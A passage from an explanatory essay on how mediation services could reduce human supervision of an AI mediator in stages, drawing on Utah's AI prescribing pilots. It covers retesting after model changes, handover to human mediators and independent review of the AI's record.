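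Changing the language creates a similar gap. An AI that handles English well may misread a polite refusal in Japanese or miss a threat in Spanish slang. Reviewers who rely on a translation may make the same mistakes.

New kinds of dispute are easier to overlook, because a large total can include only a few of them. If 280 of the 300 clean sessions concerned lost parcels and 20 concerned parking, the limit for parking disputes is about 14 per cent. Utah's tightened rule for Doctronic's pilot deals with this. At first, the pilot could advance after 250 prescriptions in total. Now each group of medicines needs 250 of its own, and the office still has to approve the move.

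After a small edit to the prompt, a mediation service could run its fixed test set and read every session for a week or two. If the model, language or kind of dispute changes, a facilitator should again approve the AI's messages before they are sent in the affected sessions, although a good earlier record might justify doing this for a shorter time. The service also needs a contract that requires the vendor to announce changes and keep the old version running during the retest. Otherwise, the vendor could change the model without notice, and the service would keep counting the new model's sessions as part of the old model's record.

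### How a party reaches a human

In Utah's prescribing pilots, patients can ask for a human at any point without giving a reason. Those who use Nolla's AI can talk to a physician for free at any hour, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The rules treat a handover to a human as the AI working correctly, and the office writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing from fewer handovers. A mediation service that rewarded its managers for every dispute settled without staff would give them a reason to limit handovers.

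The AI must also hand over to a human when nobody asks it to. Legion's AI must do so if it detects signs of suicidal thoughts, mania or severe side effects. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence regulatory mitigation agreement with ElizaChat* describes a wellness app for teenagers that must refer severe cases to "trusted adults". That rule could backfire in a family dispute, where the "trusted adult" may be the person the teenager fears.

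Handing a session over to a human is harder with two parties because one may notice the other's request. If Nora asks for a human and the joint chat stops, Tom can guess who asked and perhaps why. The request button should therefore be in her private channel, and the AI should be able to continue the joint session with something harmless or end it with the same message it uses for every break. If human mediators also join some sessions at random, Tom can infer less when one joins his.

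The mediator who takes over needs the transcript, with private remarks marked, and the reason for the handover. If Nora has to explain Tom's brother again, she may not bother. The mediator should speak to her alone before deciding whether to reopen the joint session.

These safeguards work only when staff are available to take over. Outside staffed hours, the service could restrict the AI to temporary arrangements and show an emergency number, or it could close. It should test the handover by having staff pose as parties and timing how long a human takes to reply, because even if the AI recognises every threat, the handover fails when nobody reads its messages.

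### Delay, permanence and empty approval

Reducing supervision in stages can keep useful help from people who need it. A service with ten sessions a week needs 30 weeks to collect 300 clean sessions and almost six years to collect 3,000, by which time its model will be obsolete. Doctronic's pilot was still in its first phase after seven months. Most of the planned measurements of benefit were due in later phases, so the regulators had little evidence about how much benefit patients were missing during the wait.

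The people whom the service has to turn away in the meantime bear the loss. For disputes over lost parcels, 100 sessions without a serious error might therefore be enough to move to the next stage. A small service could also pool its results with those of other services that use the same model and prompt, provided they all count serious errors in the same way.

Supervision can also last longer than it needs to. Managers don't want to be blamed for removing a safeguard shortly before something goes wrong, and trainers who are paid to review have a reason to keep saying that review is necessary. Arbitration also has a legal reason to keep supervision, because courts might not enforce an award that no human has approved, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*. Mediation doesn't have this legal problem, since the parties make the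 agreement themselves.

Permanent supervision is the right outcome for some disputes, including most divorces with children. For others, it helps to set a deadline for deciding what happens next. Utah's pilots run for up to 12 months, and the office can extend each one at most twice, by another 12 months each time. A mediation service could set a similar date for publishing its record and explaining whether the AI will advance, stay at its current stage or stop, but the AI shouldn't advance just because the date has arrived.

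The opposite danger is that the AI advances because everyone expected it to. Doctronic's original agreement lists several benchmarks for each phase, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but its section on case review sets no pass marks for them. The agreement provides for review of every case for the next 1,000 patients in the second phase, whereas Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will sample 10 per cent. The lower figure may be a reporter's error, but if it is correct, about 900 cases will go unreviewed.

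In an April 2026 letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The board had heard about the pilot only after the AI was already in use. The state refused in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), saying that a physician was still reviewing every refill. That answer is reasonable only if the physicians notice mistakes, and the early results came from Doctronic's own physicians. The state has since begun an independent evaluation and set up a working group with the board.

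Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, found the same pilot's safeguards meaningful in a commentary, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* reports that she also pointed to limited evidence before the launch and the need for independent evaluation and public results.

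No regulator requires a mediation service to have an outside check, so the service would have to arrange one itself. It could publish the AI's pass marks before the first session and let a panel of mediators, certified trainers and former parties decide whether the AI advances. The panel should include people who don't work for the service or the AI's vendor, and it should see the results of tests of whether reviewers catch planted errors.
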